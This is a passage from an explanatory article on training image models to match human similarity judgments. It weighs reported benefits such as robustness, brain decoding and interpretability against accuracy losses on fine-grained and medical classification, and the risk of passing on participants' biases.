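The studies from 2025 and 2026 also find benefits for particular purposes. AligNet improved robustness and learning from one example, though much of the improvement in learning from one example didn't depend on human judgments. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that human-aligned models make it easier to use brain recordings to identify which picture a person saw, a task where a human-like arrangement is an obvious advantage. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* finds that models which agree with people on coarse-grained similarity are also easier for people to interpret, but it finds no such link for agreement on fine detail. This is a correlation between existing models, so it doesn't show that retraining a model to agree with people would make it easier to interpret.

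*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that models agree better with people when they take context into account, which AligNet doesn't do.

### When a model's own order may be better

Sundaram and colleagues suspect that classification of flowers and breeds got worse because it depends on distinctions that people don't normally make. Two flowers of different species can look much the same to most people, so training on their judgments moves the representations of the two closer together when the classifier needs to separate them. The effect was weaker for medical images. Accuracy on tissue slides and photographs of retinas fell in four of six models, by at most 2.2 points.

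The rocks show that similarity judgments can leave out distinctions that the same kind of people use to classify. To model how people learned the ten categories, Sanders and colleagues also tried adding five features that earlier work had found useful for classification. These features were not among the eight dimensions of the similarity map, so a network could match the similarity ratings perfectly without keeping them.

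People's judgments can also include prejudices, and Sundaram and colleagues warn that a narrow group of participants could pass their own on to the model. So there is a reasonable case for leaving the distances alone in a specialised classifier that works well, and looking for faults by examining which classes it confuses and testing it with altered pictures.

Advocates of alignment don't claim that a model should copy people in every respect. Muttenthaler and colleagues penalise large changes for this reason, and Sundaram and colleagues recommend a small amount of training on judgments that suit the task. In their experiments, human-aligned models found better example pictures of retinas for a multimodal language model, but classifiers trained on the retina pictures usually did slightly worse with the aligned models. A developer could keep both the original and the aligned model and use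 the aligned one for search.

Robbins instead argues from the kind of mistakes a system makes rather than their number. A system that organises animals as people do might mistake a hairless cat for a tiger, but it is unlikely to call it an elephant. If a person has to notice and correct a classifier's errors, that could justify giving up a point or two of accuracy. None of these studies measured whether people catch more errors when a model's distances resemble their own.
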